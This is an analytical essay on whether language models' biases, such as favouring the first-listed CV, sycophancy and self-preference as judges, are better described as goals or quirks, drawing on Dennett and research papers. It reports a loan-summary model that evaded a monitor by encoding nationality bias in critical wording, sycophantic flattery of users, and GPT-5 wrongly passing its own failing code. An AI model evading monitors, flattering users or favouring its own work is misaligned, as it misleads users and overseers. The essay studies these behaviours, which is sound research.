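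Conditional traits can be too easy to find, though. If the contexts are narrow enough, any table of scores will fit some list of statements about what a model does in each one. "M is friendly in small talk and less friendly in negotiation" only repeats the table until someone tries a new conversation of either kind. The proportional account has a similar problem, because it gives a rate for any set of cases but does not determine which sets are worth naming. For C to be useful, someone has to be able to recognise it in advance, and the attribution has to hold for examples that were not used to choose it.

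The video script is informal, in the first person and meant to be spoken aloud, and any of these features could be causing the models' shift toward the Global South. Testing a diary entry, which is informal and in the first person but not read to an audience, and a formal speech, which is in the first person and spoken aloud, would help separate them. If the diary produced the same shift and the speech did not, "leans toward the South when writing informally" would be a better description than "leans toward the South in video scripts", and it would also predict what the model does in a text message.

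## What does talk of beliefs and desires add?

The description "leans toward the South when writing informally" is good only if it holds for texts that nobody used in choosing it. "The CV system wants the first candidate to win" has to meet the same standard, and it is worth saying only if it leads people to expect something they would not expect from "picks the first-listed CV 65 per cent of the time".

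### Three ways to predict one machine

Dennett describes three stances for predicting what a thing will do. The physical stance relies on the thing's physical state and the laws of nature, the design stance on what it was made to do, and the intentional stance on what a rational agent would do in its place.

Predicting the employer's CV system from the physical stance would mean following the electrical state of a great many chips. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett says people rarely try this with computers because there are too many variables. But he also says that only the physical stance can predict a malfunction. For example, knowing the system's purpose wouldn't help anyone predict that a chip will overheat and make the system print gibberish.

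Someone taking the design stance expects the system to name the candidate who better fits the job description, because its developers built it to do that. This expectation leaves out the system's tendency to favor the first CV, which nobody designed. An engineer who has measured that tendency can add it to their description of the system as a quirk.

Someone taking the intentional stance might say that the system wants to find the better candidate, or that it wants the candidate presented first to win. These two attributions lead to different predictions whenever the better candidate is presented second.

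### Real patterns

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) argues that beliefs and desires are patterns in behaviour, and that a pattern is real if it allows a description of the data that is shorter than a complete list. One can describe any picture made of black and white dots by listing the colour of every dot. If the picture shows five black bars with a few stray dots, describing the bars and listing the exceptions is shorter. A picture of pure noise has no description shorter than the full list.

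Dennett's main illustration is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on or off according to how many of their neighbours are on. A five-cell shape called a glider travels diagonally across the grid. Anyone who recognises one can predict where it will be without calculating the state of each cell, though the prediction fails if the glider hits something. In principle, the grid could contain a chess-playing computer, and the quickest way to predict its moves would be to look for good chess moves. Two observers may also attribute different beliefs to something and predict its behaviour equally well. Dennett holds that no deeper fact would then settle which observer was right.

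The philosopher Robert Nozick objected that a being able to calculate every physical event would have no need of beliefs and desires. According to *Dennett y el realismo fisicista*, Dennett replies that such a being would still miss something real. In *True Believers*, he imagines such a Martian listening to a woman on the telephone. Her husband says he is bringing his boss home for dinner, and she asks him to buy wine. A human listener can predict that a car will arrive with two people and a bottle. The Martian can too, but only by an enormous calculation, and it would be amazed that the human didn't need one.

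The same method applies to the CV system. Recording whether it picked the first or the second CV in each of 100 trials takes 100 bits. Someone who knows that it picks the first 65 per cent of the time can use a code that gives shorter labels to more likely sequences. The best such code needs about 93 bits on average, and stating the rate uses a few of the 7 bits saved, so the bias is a real but slight pattern. Adding that the system *wants* the first candidate to win saves no more bits, because that claim assigns the same probabilities to the same trials. The claim could save bits only if it also shortened the record of other things the system does.

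Jonathan Bennett's *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* turns this thought into a rule called the unity condition. People should use intentional concepts only when these unify episodes that would otherwise have little in common. He thinks the rule would have kept Dennett from attributing beliefs to thermostats. A thermostat turns the heating on whenever the room is cold, and a description of the mechanism covers every case. But when a cat waits by the fridge, cries at the bedroom door and knocks over a bag of biscuits, the description "it wants food" connects three different actions.

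### What a desire would predict

The CV system has so far done only one kind of thing. To find out whether "wants the first candidate to win" is justified, someone would have to change its situation:

| Change | If it only tends to name the first CV | If it wants the first candidate to win |
|---|---|---|
| It also writes summaries for a human reviewer | No reason to expect a lean in the summaries | The summaries flatter the first candidate |
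| Its instructions say the employer will reject whoever it names | It still tends to name the first | It tends to name the second |
| It may name the first candidate only if it cites three relevant qualifications | It names the first less often | It stretches or invents qualifications |

These test whether the system finds new means to the same end, how it responds to new information, and what it does when something is in the way. One result would not be decisive, because a system might want the first candidate to win but misunderstand the instruction about rejection, or a lean in the summaries might be a separate habit. But if all three results matched the right-hand column, a single desire would explain them more simply than three unrelated habits would.

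*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) gives a similar test for a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may be trying to make its owner believe it needs the toilet, or it may only have learned that whining gets the door opened. If the owner is clearly sceptical and the dog keeps whining in the same way, habit is the better explanation.

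They also discuss a model much closer to the hiring case. It summarised loan applications for another copy of itself, which made the decisions. Training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model came to describe applicants of other nationalities in more critical language, and the monitor did not detect the bias.

This looks like finding a new way to reach a goal after meeting an obstacle. However, training also rewarded the new approach, so the finished model may simply have a habit of writing critically about certain nationalities. Smith and colleagues think a habit is more likely because the training was so narrow. A better test would introduce an obstacle not present in training, such as a second monitor that penalises critical language. The model might then leave out favourable facts instead, without further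 training. We would expect this if it had a desire, but not if it had only the habit.

### How can a rational agent be biased?

Taking the intentional stance means assuming that a thing is rational, but many biases are failures of rationality, so the stance seems least useful for describing biases. Stephen Stich raised this kind of objection in *Dennett on intentional systems* (1981). People often hold inconsistent beliefs and draw bad conclusions, and everyday psychology describes them as doing so. If only rational agents had beliefs, these descriptions would make no sense. In *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?*, Stich cites psychological experiments on reasoning whose results, he says, "would appall Aristotle".

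One example in their exchange is a boy who sells lemonade for 12 cents a glass. A customer gives him 25 cents, and he hands back 11 instead of 13. It seems natural to say he has a false belief, but it is hard to say which one. He may think 25 minus 12 is 11, or that he has handed over 13 cents, or he may not have thought about it at all. Dennett replies that there may be no exact answer. Most of what the boy does, including his embarrassment when the customer complains, fits someone who wants to give the right change and generally knows how. To explain the slip itself, one has to drop to the design stance and look at how he does subtraction.

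Dennett also denied that rationality meant perfect logic, and Stich later conceded that believers must be at least minimally rational. This narrows their disagreement to how irrational something can be and still be described as having beliefs.

Some biases don't require a background of rational behaviour. We can call the shop scale that favours its left side biased without treating it as an agent. But saying that a system "overrates the first candidate" implies that it rates candidates. A program that picks the first CV even when it is blank doesn't overrate anyone, because the contents of the CVs don't affect its choice. The models that Yin and colleagues tested did respond to the contents, since they still favoured some CVs over others once the order was balanced, so it makes sense to say that position distorted a judgement.

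The best description of such a model combines two stances. "It is trying to choose the better candidate" explains its response to merit, and "it adds a little to whichever comes first" explains its errors. Together they predict more than "it wants the first candidate to win", which doesn't explain why a strong second candidate does better than a weak one. So the intentional stance is more useful here for describing what the system does well than for describing its bias.

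Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, use human biases to answer the objection that language models' mistakes show they can't reason. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people answer "two" without noticing that it was Noah's Ark. Language models have made a similar mistake with an old riddle in which a father dies in a car crash and a surgeon says of the injured son, "that boy is my son". The traditional answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother, and some models gave this answer even to a version in which the mother had died. In both cases, a familiar question may have prompted a familiar answer too quickly. Nobody concludes from the Moses question that people can't reason, so one such mistake doesn't show that a model can't. But Grzankowski and colleagues accept that a sufficiently catastrophic pattern of errors would be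 strong evidence against an ability.

### Measuring agency

Several researchers have turned Dennett's idea into mathematics. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two kinds of hypothesis about a system. A device hypothesis gives a rule for turning inputs into outputs, while an agent hypothesis gives a goal and derives the outputs from it. An observer can then use Bayes' rule to calculate how far the system's behaviour should shift their confidence from one to the other. The full method covers many rules and goals and gives simpler ones more weight, but two hypotheses are enough to show how it works.

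Suppose the instructions tell the CV system that the employer will reject whoever it names. On the device hypothesis, it names the first-listed candidate with probability 0.65 regardless. On the agent hypothesis, it wants the first-listed candidate to be hired and acts accordingly with probability 0.65, so it should now name the *second* with that probability. In 20 new trials, it names the first 13 times and the second 7 times. The probability of this record is 0.65¹³ × 0.35⁷ if the system is a device and 0.35¹³ × 0.65⁷ if it is an agent. Dividing one by the other gives:

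(0.65 ÷ 0.35)⁶ ≈ 41

If the two hypotheses were equally likely beforehand, the probability of the agent hypothesis has fallen to 1 in 42, or about 2.4 per cent. If the system had named the second candidate 13 times, the same odds would favour the agent hypothesis. The original 100 trials could not distinguish the hypotheses, and more trials of the same kind would not have helped, because their results are equally probable under both.

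*Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its way of acting if its actions affected the world differently. To test for this, an experimenter changes the link between an action and its result, then checks whether the system's rule for choosing actions changes too. A thermostat fails this test because it would still switch the heater on in the cold if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. The CV system in the example also fails, since it named the first candidate as often as before.

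A model with fixed weights can respond to such a change only if something in its context reveals it. Its choices might also change if its developers retrained it under the new arrangement. Whether the CV system counts as an agent may therefore depend on whether "the system" includes the training process.

MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, give a number instead of a verdict. They take a goal and consider a range of ideal agents, from one that pursues it perfectly to one that acts at random. They then find the ideal agent that best predicts the system's choices and calculate how much better it does than a random guess. If the goal is to get the first-listed candidate hired, and the system manages this 65 per cent of the time, the score in bits per decision is:

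0.65 × log₂(0.65 ÷ 0.5) + 0.35 × log₂(0.35 ÷ 0.5) ≈ 0.066

The highest possible score is 1. Over 100 trials, 0.066 bits per decision comes to the same 7 bits that the short code saved. If half the trials use the reversed instruction, the device gets the first-listed candidate hired in 65 per cent of the ordinary trials and 35 per cent of the reversed ones. That averages 50 per cent, so the device's score falls to zero, while the agent's stays at 0.066. On ordinary trials alone, both would score the same.

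Someone still has to choose which goals to test, and a high score cannot single out one of them, because different goals may lead to the same choices. A low score may also reflect a lack of skill. To separate skill from motivation, *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt et al., 2025) first used small subtasks to estimate what each model could do, then measured how fully it used those abilities in longer tasks that required gathering information, thinking hard and carrying out a plan. Most of the models did less than their abilities allowed, and instructions meant to motivate them had only a moderate effect. But the experimenters supplied the goals, so the results are evidence about how models pursue assigned goals, not about whether they have their own. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

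### Beliefs that change with the prompt

To predict an action, one needs to know both the agent's beliefs and its desires. Smith and colleagues point out that knowing any two of belief, desire and action helps in guessing the third. Observers can usually assume that an animal wants something such as food or safety, then work out its beliefs from its actions, but they are often unsure of both the beliefs and the desires of a language model.

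The beliefs may not stay fixed either. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, another company's model, they found it very difficult to get it to say otherwise. Telling it to "pretend" to be Qwen did not have this effect. They also tried a prompt that cast it as a Secret Service agent guarding a facility under the White House. Gemini 2.5 Pro responded with stage directions about its rigid posture, and with prompts of this kind, an instruction to stop role-playing almost always made it identify itself as Gemini. Smith and colleagues conclude that telling Gemini it was Qwen probably changed what it believed about itself.

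The contrast between the prompts is good evidence that Gemini was not treating them all as fiction. It is weaker evidence that Gemini's beliefs changed, because the only behaviour we have is what Gemini wrote about itself. Smith and colleagues say elsewhere in the paper that when a chatbot only talks, observers have no separate actions to check its words against.

Attributing beliefs and desires can help to decide between explanations. In one test, a user told Gemma 3 that a correct answer about viruses would help them build a biological weapon, and asked it to reply with a single letter. Gemma often gave a wrong letter and then added that it was deliberately trying to disrupt the user's plan. If it had been trying to deceive the user, it should not have revealed its attempt to disrupt the plan. Smith and colleagues think the reply was more likely a compromise between refusing and following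 the instruction to give one letter.

Goldstein and Levinstein consider instability potentially the most serious threat to the view that language models have beliefs and desires. They suggest two replies. The first is that every conversation produces a separate agent, so one agent wants to win at chess and another to write a good poem. The second is that a stable desire, such as the desire to please the user, underlies the varied answers. The second reply is hard to test, since almost any answer might please somebody. It would gain support if people could predict which answer a particular user would like, and the model then gave that answer even when its instructions or the facts favored a different one.

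Coding agents offer better evidence than conversations because their actions have visible results. An agent may write a plan, edit several files, run the tests and try another approach when they fail. We might naturally say that it believes the fault is in one file and wants the program to work. This description meets Bennett's condition because the desire connects quite different actions. Goldstein and Levinstein still leave the question open. The user supplies the goal, many agents start each session with no memory of the last, and the apparent goal may be a patchwork of tendencies from training and instructions. An assigned goal can still be a goal, as it is for an employee, so the patchwork seems the more serious worry.

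### Can such descriptions be literally true?

In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) accepts that the intentional stance is often harmless shorthand. People who say "My phone thinks we're in the car park" don't mean it literally. He worries that the shorthand is riskier with language models because their replies are so human-like. He argues that a model on its own only predicts likely words, and "knows" that Burundi is south of Rwanda at most as an encyclopedia does. But a simple chatbot can state this fact just as a person would, which makes it easy to assume that both know it. Shanahan thinks it at least makes sense to say that a whole system has beliefs, but he denies that a simple question-answering system has any, because it can't check its words against the world.

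He never ruled out that a system based on a language model could have beliefs. His argument is also weaker when applied to an agent that runs a program, sees it fail and corrects its own explanation of the fault. In 2023, Shanahan and colleagues proposed treating chatbots as playing a role, which lets users talk about what the character wants without supposing that the machine wants anything.

*Three frameworks for AI mentality* (Shevlin, 2026) compares three views about attributing mental states to language models. On the "mindless machines" view, such attributions are false and inappropriate. On the "mere roleplay" view, they are useful but not literally true. Shevlin objects to the roleplay view that when an actor plays an angry man, the actor's own intentions explain the performance. If a chatbot is only playing a part, something still has to explain how it keeps to the part while searching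 the web and taking in new information. He thinks a third view may be right, that models are minimal cognitive agents with states that resemble beliefs and desires to some degree.

A defender of the role-play view could answer that training explains the performance, so we don't need to assume a further agent. Shevlin thinks this answer is adequate for older models, which drifted between voices, but not for recent assistants that pursue tasks consistently.

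He also distinguishes shallow mental concepts, which depend mainly on what a thing does, from deep ones, which depend on how it works inside. English speakers say that aeroplanes fly but not that submarines swim, because "swim" implies a certain way of moving. Nausea is deep, whereas belief may be shallow enough to apply to a machine. The philosopher Jerry Fodor, by contrast, held that thinking requires internal representations with a particular structure, so on his view a system could behave exactly as if it had beliefs and still have none.

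Grzankowski, Shevlin and colleagues criticise the claim that a model is "just predicting the next token" because it explains any output after the fact but doesn't help anyone predict which output will appear. By contrast, the claim that a model can work out what other people believe predicts that it will succeed on new problems about people with false beliefs. This is a good reply to a vague dismissal, but it has less force against a specific rival explanation, such as "the model gives a slightly higher score to whichever CV comes first", which makes clear predictions without mentioning any mental state.

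Their own position is modest inflationism, the view that people can attribute beliefs and desires to models in an undemanding sense but should be much more cautious about attributing consciousness. One objection is that this becomes trivial if "belief" means whatever state the model has. They answer that the undemanding sense still refers to a real kind of mental state, though a simpler one than human belief.

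David Chalmers avoids the dispute over the word by using the terms "quasi-belief" and "quasi-desire". A system has a quasi-belief if its behaviour can be interpreted as if it had the belief, whether or not it does, and quasi-desires work the same way. He uses these notions to ask what people are talking to when they talk to a chatbot. A quasi-desire would be as useful as a desire for predicting what the CV system does, and the claim that the system has one would have to pass the same tests.

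### The cost of being wrong

People tend to see agents where there are none. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, describe an evolutionary explanation for this. Mistaking a bush in the wind for a predator does little harm, but failing to notice a real predator may be fatal. With chatbots, seeing an agent that isn't there can be harmful too. Freire and colleagues list twenty-one concerns about treating AI systems as human, ranging from effects on what people believe to effects on institutions.

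Shevlin describes a version of Claude that ran a vending machine in Anthropic's offices and said it would deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anyone who took this as a sincere intention and expected a delivery would have been wrong. He also cites a 2025 survey of more than 3,000 people in seventy countries, in which roughly a third said they had at some point believed their chatbot was sentient or conscious.

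An employer who attributes a desire too readily could choose the wrong remedy. If they think the system *wants* the first candidate to win, they may try to reason with it in the instructions. In the research from Columbia Business School, such an instruction barely helped, but pooling answers did help.

The opposite mistake is to treat a goal as a quirk. If the loan model really were trying to favour certain nationalities, it would respond to each new filter by looking for another way to favour them. Failing to recognise a desire could also be a moral mistake. Goldstein and Levinstein note that, on one influential view, whether something can be harmed depends partly on whether it has desires that can be frustrated, although consciousness may also be necessary.

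An employer can guard against both mistakes without deciding whether the system has desires. Showing it each pair of CVs in both orders deals with a simple bias toward whichever comes first. The employer can then check whether the system has started to favour the same candidates in its summaries instead.

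## Can behaviour show whether a tendency is a bias or a goal?

Suppose the employer finds that the system's summaries do flatter the first-listed candidate. The system could be using the summaries as a second way to get that person hired. It could also be trying to find the better candidate but overrating whoever comes first, which would make its summary of that person warmer too. A bias in this sense is a flaw in how a system pursues its goal, so the same tendency can be a flawed pursuit of one goal or a competent pursuit of another.

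In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a result about this ambiguity, with people in mind. A machine that learns what people want by watching them has to tell their goals from their mistakes, so that it can help them reach the goals without copying the mistakes.

### One policy, many explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann describe an agent with three mathematical objects. Its policy is the complete rule for what it does in every situation. Its reward function gives a score to each action in each situation, and represents what the agent wants. Its planner turns a reward function into a policy, and contains all of the agent's rationality and all of its biases:

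policy = planner(reward)

An observer sees only the policy and has to work back to the other two. To see why this is hard, take a simplified CV system that has no randomness. It scores each CV for merit out of ten, adds one point to whichever comes first, and names the candidate with the higher total. If the first CV scores 6 and the second 6.5, it names the first. If the second scores 8, it names the second. All of these pairs produce exactly that policy:

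| Explanation | Reward | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Overrates the first | The chosen candidate's merit | Adds a point to the first CV, then picks the higher score |
| Values first place | Merit, plus a point for coming first | Flawless |
| Values its own choices | One point for whatever the system in fact does | Flawless |
| Values nothing | Always zero | Ignores the reward and follows the usual rule |
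| Reversed | Lack of merit | Reverses the reward, then does the same as "overrates the first" |

Most people would call the system biased based on the first line of the table, but would say it has an unusual goal based on the second. In the last line, the system's goal is to pick the worst candidate, but it pursues that goal so badly that it usually picks a good one.

For any policy and any reward function, some planner would produce that policy from that reward function, because a planner can ignore its reward. The system's choices are therefore compatible with any goal, including hiring the candidate with the longest surname.

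### Why simplicity does not settle it

When several hypotheses fit the data, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given object. Suppose the shortest program for the system's policy is 1,000 bits long. If a planner and a reward fit the policy, adding the instruction "apply the planner to the reward" to their program gives a program for the policy. If that instruction takes 20 bits, the pair's program must be at least 980 bits long, because otherwise the policy would have a program shorter than 1,000 bits.

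Conversely, adding "ignore the reward and do this" to the program for the policy gives the "values nothing" pair. If that also takes 20 bits, the pair needs at most 1,020, which is within 40 bits of the shortest possible pair. The "values its own choices" pair is about as short, and the reversed pair is longer than the pair it came from by only two changes of sign. A preference for simplicity therefore can't exclude these explanations, and counting the program's running time as well doesn't change this much. The argument assumes a reasonable programming language, since someone could design one in which the sensible pair had a one-letter name.

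Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that the sensible pair is usually longer than the absurd ones, so that simplicity would favour the absurd ones. A sensible account of a person has to specify how large each bias is. For example, irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for goods, and the account would have to explain why they seem to affect the price of chocolate more than the price of wine. These details make the sensible pair complicated, but the policy is complicated too, and the sensible pair could still be the shortest way of producing it, as it more or less is in the CV example.

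The tendency could still be either a bias or a goal. "Overrates the first" and "values first place" both describe a system that adds a point to the first CV. They differ only in whether that instruction is part of the planner or the reward, and moving it from one to the other adds almost no complexity to the description.

### What can break the tie

More observation alone cannot show whether a tendency is a bias or a goal, because the proof already assumes an observer who knows what the agent would do in every possible situation. Telling the system that the employer will reject whoever it names might therefore seem pointless. If it still names the first candidate, someone can argue that it only ever wanted to *name* the first, or that it wanted the first hired and planned badly.

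The test works once we assume, for example, that the system's goal stays the same when its instructions change and that the system is competent enough to use the information in them. Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions of this kind normative, because they concern which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They don't follow from the behaviour, but some are much more reasonable than others, and a goal that has to be redescribed after every experiment can't be used to predict anything.

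Knowing how a system was trained can support such assumptions. If the developers shuffled the CVs and rewarded the system for agreeing with experts about merit, nothing in training favoured first place, so it would be odd for the system to value that position. If they trained it on the decisions of recruiters who tended to hire from the top of the pile, both readings are still possible, because the system may have learned either to overrate those candidates or to value their position for its own sake.

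Evidence from inside a system can help when its behaviour fits more than one explanation. In an example by Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls, meaning that she stays in and the better hand wins the money. Her cards are very strong, but Bob has been betting as if his were stronger. She may want the money and be relying on her cards, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and be relying on his confidence. These goals are opposites, yet both lead her to call. If we could read her program, we might find that it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when that chance is above one half, or that it uses Bob's behaviour instead and calls when the chance is below one half.

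For the CV system, the equivalent would be to find its internal estimate of each CV's merit. If the estimate rises when a CV moves to first place, the system overrates whichever CV comes first. If the estimate stays the same and position affects only the final choice, that is some evidence that the system values first place, though a crude tie-breaking rule would look similar. This test depends on identifying the estimate correctly, which is easy in Alice's program only because its variables have helpful names.

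### Don't people manage this every day?

People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and their judgments often agree. If someone runs for a train and misses it, nobody concludes that they wanted to miss it. The theorem may therefore seem to raise a purely philosophical doubt, like doubt about whether other people exist.

Armstrong and Mindermann answer that the theorem also applies to human observers, so people must rely on shared assumptions beyond simplicity when they interpret each other. Asking the other person doesn't avoid this, because the answer is also behaviour, and the observer has to decide whether it is honest. The assumptions are also only partly shared. In one study they cite, Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same actions. In another, people disagreed about which choices between gambles were rational, and some changed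 their minds after hearing an argument.

I think the everyday success is real, but it gives only moderate support to the same practice with AI systems.

The assumptions work for people partly because people have similar bodies and needs, so an observer can guess that a stranger would rather catch a train than miss it. Language models learned from human writing, so some of the same assumptions may hold for them, but they have no hunger or fatigue to help an observer narrow down what they might want. But experimenters can rerun a model from the same starting point, tell it that it is somebody else and inspect its activity, all of which are hard to do with a person.

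### Flattery: a wish to please?

The usual definition of sycophancy includes a motive. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) reports that researchers call a model sycophantic if it adapts its output "to please users", even when the result is wrong. It also notes that Lim and Lee replaced "sycophancy" with "agreeableness bias" between two versions of one paper in 2024. The behaviour was the same, but the first term suggests a goal and the second suggests a flaw.

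That behaviour is common. The ELEPHANT benchmark measured how far 11 models protect a user's self-image, for example by validating what the user did. According to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), the models did this 45 percentage points more than people, and in 48 per cent of cases they affirmed whichever side of a moral conflict the user took. In those cases, the reply depended on the user rather than on a fixed opinion, as it does when a model switches sides on taxes because Anna has.

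A model that changes its answer when a user disagrees could be trying to please the user, or trying to be accurate and making a mistake. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes research that treats sycophancy as a departure from Bayes' rule, in which models change their answers too much when they learn what the user believes. Suppose a model is 90 per cent sure of an answer, which is odds of 9 to 1, and the user disagrees. If users are twice as likely to disagree when the answer is wrong as when it is right, the odds should fall to 4.5 to 1, or about 82 per cent. If the model's confidence instead falls to 40 per cent, it may be aiming for accuracy but giving the user's opinion too much weight, or it may be aiming to agree with the user and succeeding.

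A model that treats the user's opinion as evidence should give way more readily to a doctor than to a layperson on a medical question. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* summarises a 2026 analysis of seven fairly small models, in which a plain statement of opinion reliably produced sycophancy but a claim to expertise made almost no difference. This counts against the idea that sycophancy is a flawed attempt to be accurate. It is consistent with a wish to please, since laypeople enjoy agreement too, and with a habit of agreeing with any stated opinion.

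Training on people's rankings of replies could have produced a sycophantic habit. Sharma and colleagues analysed about 15,000 choices between pairs of replies and, as *PARROT* (2025) recounts, estimated that matching the user's beliefs made a reply about 6 per cent more likely to be chosen. But rewarding pleasing replies could create either a habit of pleasing or a wish to please. Evidence also conflicts on whether sycophancy begins before this training. Perez and colleagues found it in pretrained models, but a later attempt to reproduce this with OpenAI's pretrained models failed.

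Measurements inside models are more informative. If a single goal caused all sycophancy, we might expect its forms to increase and decrease together. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, found that they could strengthen or weaken sycophantic agreement without affecting sycophantic praise, and vice versa. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, compared three proposed modes of sycophancy in 948 situations involving social pressure. A program given only the text identified the mode 57.8 per cent of the time, while the model's internal activity separated the modes perfectly from its fourteenth layer onward. Part of that separation may reflect differences between the situations, since the modes responded most strongly to different inputs.

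These results make one simple "flattery setting" unlikely. They are weaker evidence against a wish to please, because a person with that wish also uses different abilities to agree and to compliment. Changing what pleases the user would distinguish a wish from a habit. An experimenter could give the model a note saying that a certain customer enjoys being corrected and cancels their subscription when an assistant agrees too easily. The customer then states a false opinion. A model with a wish to please should correct this customer more often than others, whereas a model with a habit of agreeing should agree as usual. The note must not read like an instruction to be critical, since the model might obey it. It would also help to use tastes that training is unlikely to have covered, because a model can learn a separate habit for each familiar type of customer.

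### Do models favour themselves or familiar text?

Models that act as judges often rate their own answers above those of other models. Some of this preference reflects the quality of the answers rather than a bias or a goal. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used questions with known answers and found that stronger models preferred their own answers more, largely because those answers were better. Judges still showed a harmful preference for their own wrong answers, mainly on questions they had done badly on.

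Such a judge may favour itself, or it may simply be unable to tell right from wrong on a hard question. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separated these by adding a control. They measured how likely a judge was to vote for its own inferior answer over a better one, then replaced its answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question. Any excess in the judge's votes for itself is self-preference. Three of their results show how much the control matters:

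| Judge and task | Vote for own inferior answer | Vote for another model's | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 35.5% | 35.2% | 0.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, general knowledge | 62.0% | 42.7% | 19.3 |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 49.2% | 67.0% | −17.8 |

All three models would appear to prefer their own output without the control, but with it Llama is neutral and GPT-4 is harder on itself than on others. Roytburg and colleagues conclude that the control explains all but 10.4 per cent of the self-preference measured over 37,448 comparisons. That average combines opposite results, and for Qwen nearly a third of the effect remained. However, the Qwen result comes from only 50 examples, and the models tested are old.

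A newer model gave a much larger effect. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) asked models to judge whether programs would pass particular tests, which a computer can check. GPT-5 wrongly passed 38 per cent of the tests its own programs had failed, compared with an average of 1.9 per cent for programs by unrelated models. This comparison is not quite fair, because strong models' mistakes are harder to spot. But on tests that GPT-5 and one of three other strong models had both failed, GPT-5 was still about 5 to 12 times as likely to wrongly pass its own program as the other model's. One explanation without favouritism is that a model misunderstands a task in the same way when it writes a program and when it checks it. Roytburg and colleagues tested for this by using only other models' answers that contained the same mistake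 as the judge's. Their results hardly changed, but they did not test GPT-5.

The remaining self-preference could come from familiarity. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) suggests that judges in effect treat text as good when they find it probable, and a model usually finds its own text the most probable. Pombal and colleagues sorted outputs by perplexity, a measure of how improbable a model finds a text, for nine judges. They then calculated how many times as likely the judges were to pass their own failed outputs as other models' failed outputs. Among the most predictable outputs, the ratio was 0.94 for following instructions, 1.03 for medical conversations and 1.48 for programs. Familiarity could therefore account for the self-preference in the first two tasks, which was small to begin with, but something else seems to contribute to it for programs.

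The same judges also had to say whether they had written each output. For programs, the ratio was 1.88 when a judge recognised its own work and 0.72 when it did not. This correlation is consistent with judges favouring their own work, but also with judges favouring familiar text, because familiarity may be why a judge recognises its work.

Neither reading explains why some models rate their own output lower than others'. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) found that 8 of 20 models favoured their own output, 9 disfavoured it and 3 were close to neutral. If familiarity always raised a judge's ratings, or if models generally favoured themselves, nearly all 20 should have shown the same preference. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), which tested how one judge treats answers in different languages, found only a modest correlation between perplexity and preference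 (about −0.3 to −0.4).

A direct test has to change the identity a model adopts without changing its weights. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) reports such a test, in which GPT-4o had to match good and bad words with "GPT" or "Gemini". With no instructions about its identity, it favoured GPT in 53 per cent of its answers, which is close to chance. This rose to 94 per cent when the experimenters told it that it was ChatGPT, and fell to 0.2 per cent when they told it that it was Gemini. Familiarity with the two names can't explain these differences, because the same network gave all the answers.

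The effect extended to hiring. GPT-4o rated a job candidate who had praised either GPT or Gemini and dismissed the other. As "ChatGPT", it rated the candidate who praised GPT at 5.17 out of 7 and the one who praised Gemini at 4.98. As "Gemini", it rated them at 5.05 and 5.12, respectively. Lehr and colleagues argue that this was not role-play, since telling the models to be neutral barely reduced the bias. This is weak evidence against role-play, because a model can play ChatGPT and still fail to be neutral. The results also don't establish that the model has a goal of promoting itself. An association between "me" and "good" would produce the same results, just as a flattering summary of the first candidate could come from overrating that candidate.

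Lehr and colleagues tested names and companies, so their results don't show why models prefer their own text. An experimenter could combine the two methods by giving a judge pairs of answers, one its own and one from another model, with labels that are sometimes correct and sometimes swapped. If the preference followed the label, the judge would be favouring whatever it took to be its own. If it followed the text, familiarity or a shared mistake would be the better explanation. To find out whether a preference for the label was also a goal, the experimenter could add that the higher-rated answer will be used to train a rival model to replace the judge. A judge that only associated "mine" with "good" would have no reason to lower its rating of the answer labelled as its own.

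## What has the disposition: the model, the character or the conversation?

GPT-4o favoured GPT when its instructions named it ChatGPT and Gemini when they named it Gemini, so "GPT-4o is biased toward GPT" is at best partly true. One could say instead that GPT-4o is disposed to favour whichever product its instructions name, or that it presented two characters, ChatGPT and Gemini, each of which favoured itself. A character, often called a persona, is the personality a model presents in a conversation. Both descriptions fit the results, but the first attributes the tendency to the model and the second attributes it to the characters.

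### Five possible bearers

| Bearer | It has the bias if | The bias lasts until |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Its weights produce the lean in many kinds of conversation | Developers retrain or replace it |
| A running copy on hardware | Answers from one machine lean, and answers from others with the same weights do not | Engineers repair or replace the machine |
| A conversation | The lean appears after what has happened in this conversation, and not in a fresh one | The conversation ends |
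| A character | The lean appears whenever the model presents that character | The model can no longer present it |
| A product | The answers that customers receive lean, whatever produces them | The company changes the part responsible |

How to deal with a bias depends on the last column. If the employer's system has begun to favour the first CV because of something earlier in a long conversation, starting a new conversation will remove the bias. If the bias is in the weights, it will persist in new conversations, and the employer can only work around it or ask the developer to retrain the model.

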